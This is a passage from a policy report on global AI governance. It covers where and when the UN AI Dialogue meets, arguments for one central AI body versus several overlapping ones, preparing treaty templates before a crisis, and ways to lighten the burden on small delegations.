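The AI Dialogue uses the cheapest part of the chemicals model, meeting in the same city and week as related events but without a shared agenda, a shared budget or a joint plenary. In July 2026 it met alongside the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum. In 2027 it is due to meet in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

Holding the AI meetings in one week suits technology ministries. An official from a distant capital could attend Geneva's AI week in seven days, five in meetings and two travelling, whereas three separate trips would have taken 11 days.

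The shared week suits permanent missions less well because it clashed with the PABS round. Starting the Dialogue two weeks later would have avoided the clash, but the other technology meetings would have had to move as well.

Because the sessions move between cities, the diplomat who learned the subject in Geneva in 2026 will probably not be the one who covers it in New York in 2027. A country can send the same person to both, but then it pays for the travel that the shared week was supposed to save.

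### One institution for AI or several

Since 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres have both supported a body for advanced AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) had already set out both sides of the argument about centralising AI governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade near the centralised end and the environment near the fragmented end.

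They give two main arguments for a central body. First, it has more power to settle contradictions between treaties, which can otherwise last for decades. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its members agreed to phase these down only in 2016. Second, a central body is cheaper to take part in, because governments attend fewer meetings and write fewer reports. Secretariats also don't each have to hire scarce machine-learning experts.

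One argument against a single institution is that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. A single institution is also fragile, because companies or powerful governments need to capture only one body, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Finally, it has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators kept legal obligations in the Paris Agreement light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it later withdrew.

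Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad design could be worse. The risk of locking in a bad design has looked more pressing since they wrote. The United States and China both have far more at stake in AI than other countries do, which is one of the conditions they expected to prolong talks on a central body.

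Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for several overlapping institutions instead. It divides the work into four parts: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits, and protecting collective security. Each part could have its own members, so a disagreement over military AI need not delay training for poorer countries, and governments could make progress without a treaty. It acknowledges that nobody would be in charge of filling gaps and that governments could choose whichever forum suited them.

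Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in their Brookings Institution paper, *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They consider consolidation premature because nobody can predict how AI will develop. They compare good governance to the internet, which keeps working when one route fails, and see several bodies working on the same problem as natural experiments from which the best answer can emerge.

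Duplication is useful to the system as a whole, but it strains small missions, which have to attend the processes that fail as well as those that succeed. Kerry and colleagues call for wider access to the bodies that write technical standards, especially for poorer countries, but access to ten bodies does little for a government that can staff only one. Schoemaker (2026) describes in *The Politics of Inevitability* how competition between American, Chinese and UN models also narrows the choices of states with limited capacity.

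Small states may lose less by missing some meetings than they fear. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents on AI from nine major international bodies, including the UN, the African Union and the G20. It described different approaches with shared priorities, although there was reason to expect a split along geopolitical lines. If the texts largely agree, a government can follow one or two forums closely and read the results of the others. That works for statements of principle but would not work for binding rules, where one clause can decide who pays.

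Sharing evidence can save some of the time a central body would save, without its risks. In the estimates above, four treaty bodies spend six extra days a year repeating the basics. If they all started from one scientific report, a country could save up to nine delegate-days. The UN's scientific panel could supply that report for health and climate talks, but not for the CCW, because the panel's mandate excludes military uses.

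### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that any design will produce strong rules in current conditions. They argue that governments may agree to such rules only after an AI crisis, such as a failure that spreads through financial markets or a loss of control over an AI system. They recommend that governments prepare now by drafting treaty templates, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and opening back-channels between rivals.

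Their best example is the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986. By that September, members of the IAEA had adopted two conventions, on early warning and on emergency assistance. They could move so fast partly because the agency already existed and had drafted guidelines on both subjects. Existing committees of regulators likewise wrote stricter rules for banks in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08.

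COVID-19 shows the risk of relying on a crisis to produce an agreement. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet more than six years after it began, governments still have not finished the PABS annex. A crisis can make ministers want an agreement, but it can't settle who should pay for it, and the urgency fades. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and argue only that preparation makes a good outcome more likely.

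Drafting a template in advance takes few delegate-days, because a few lawyers and engineers can do it without a conference. Three weeks of emergency talks in two rooms would take 45 delegate-days including preparation, which is all the working time of a three-person mission over those weeks. Small states would have to drop all other subjects or accept a text that others had written. They would therefore gain a good deal from helping to draft the templates beforehand, when they can choose the week.

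### One framework for several global risks

Some campaigners want governments to treat the largest risks together. The Elders, a group of former leaders whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007, group climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as threats to humanity's survival. In February 2024 they and the Future of Life Institute asked governments in an open letter for "long-view leadership" on all four. But they made a separate request for each: money for the move away from fossil fuels, a fair pandemic treaty, new nuclear arms talks and global governance of AI. A shared appeal like this takes almost no attention from diplomats, because it doesn't move or merge any negotiations.

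Governments came closest to a joint framework with the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. Its 56 non-binding actions cover nuclear disarmament, climate change, technology and other issues. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment, but the Assembly voted 143 to seven not to consider the amendment. Negotiators still split up the work, with separate talks and chairs for the Global Digital Compact, which led to the AI Dialogue. Governments attached the Compact to the Pact at the end.

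The Pact shows that a broad text can lead to a new forum if it commits states to little. A binding version would face stronger objections. Each subject has different opponents, so Russia's views on warheads or Saudi Arabia's on oil could hold up rules on AI. The four risks also need different remedies, and Cihon and colleagues expect a central body to work best when its issues are coherent. Poorer countries might also object that an agenda chosen by scale of danger would leave out debt and development, which their governments care about most.

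Joint work on emergencies is more promising, since a pandemic and an AI failure might both require governments to contact each other quickly. Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that the UN could convene after any major global shock. Governments were wary of giving him new powers, and in the Pact they asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, in consultation with them.

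### Cheaper help for small delegations

Whatever design governments choose, they can reduce the burden on small states. Pooling delegates saves the most time. Four countries that each followed the separate AI process would together spend 144 delegate-days a year. If they shared one delegate and each spent two days per session agreeing on instructions, they would spend 68. But the countries must want roughly the same thing, and one person usually can't cast several countries' votes. Sharing offices is simpler, and the Commonwealth already runs offices in New York and Geneva where small states can rent space cheaply.

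Travel funds help countries without a mission in the host city. If a trip cost $6,000, the chemicals secretariat's expected savings from holding its 2013 conferences together would have paid for 200 to 245 trips, enough to bring one more delegate from almost every member. Members chose to put savings into carrying out the treaties instead. When a fund relies on donations, as the AI Dialogue's does, delegates may not know until shortly before a meeting whether they can go.

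Training fairly quickly saves delegates more time than it takes, if they stay in post. A five-day course that halved the time a delegate needed to prepare for 24 meeting days would save six days in the first year. Most diplomats move on after a few years, so missions have to keep repeating the course. The chemicals treaties use 23 regional centres, mostly in developing countries. Boljkovac and colleagues consider the centres' training cheaper and better suited to local needs than courses run from headquarters. But Risby and Amador found in 2012 that the centres had little money for joint work on the three treaties, so centres also need funding after they are set up.

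Remote access removes the need to travel but not the time difference. A delegate in Fiji who followed a November meeting in Geneva online would work from about 9 p.m. to midnight and again from 2 to 5 a.m. Remote delegates also miss the corridor conversations where much of the bargaining happens, as it did at the CCW conference. Remote access works best for briefings and technical sessions, and for letting a lawyer in the capital advise a colleague in the room.

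AI tools can summarise reports, translate drafts and compare a new text with the last one, which would most help missions that can't read everything they receive. Governments would have to be sure that the tool kept their negotiating instructions confidential, particularly if a company from a rival country ran it, and someone would still need to check the important clauses. In the estimates above, preparation and reporting take a third of the time, so even a tool that did all of that work would only cut the time for a separate AI process from 36 delegate-days to 24, because delegates have to attend the rest in person.
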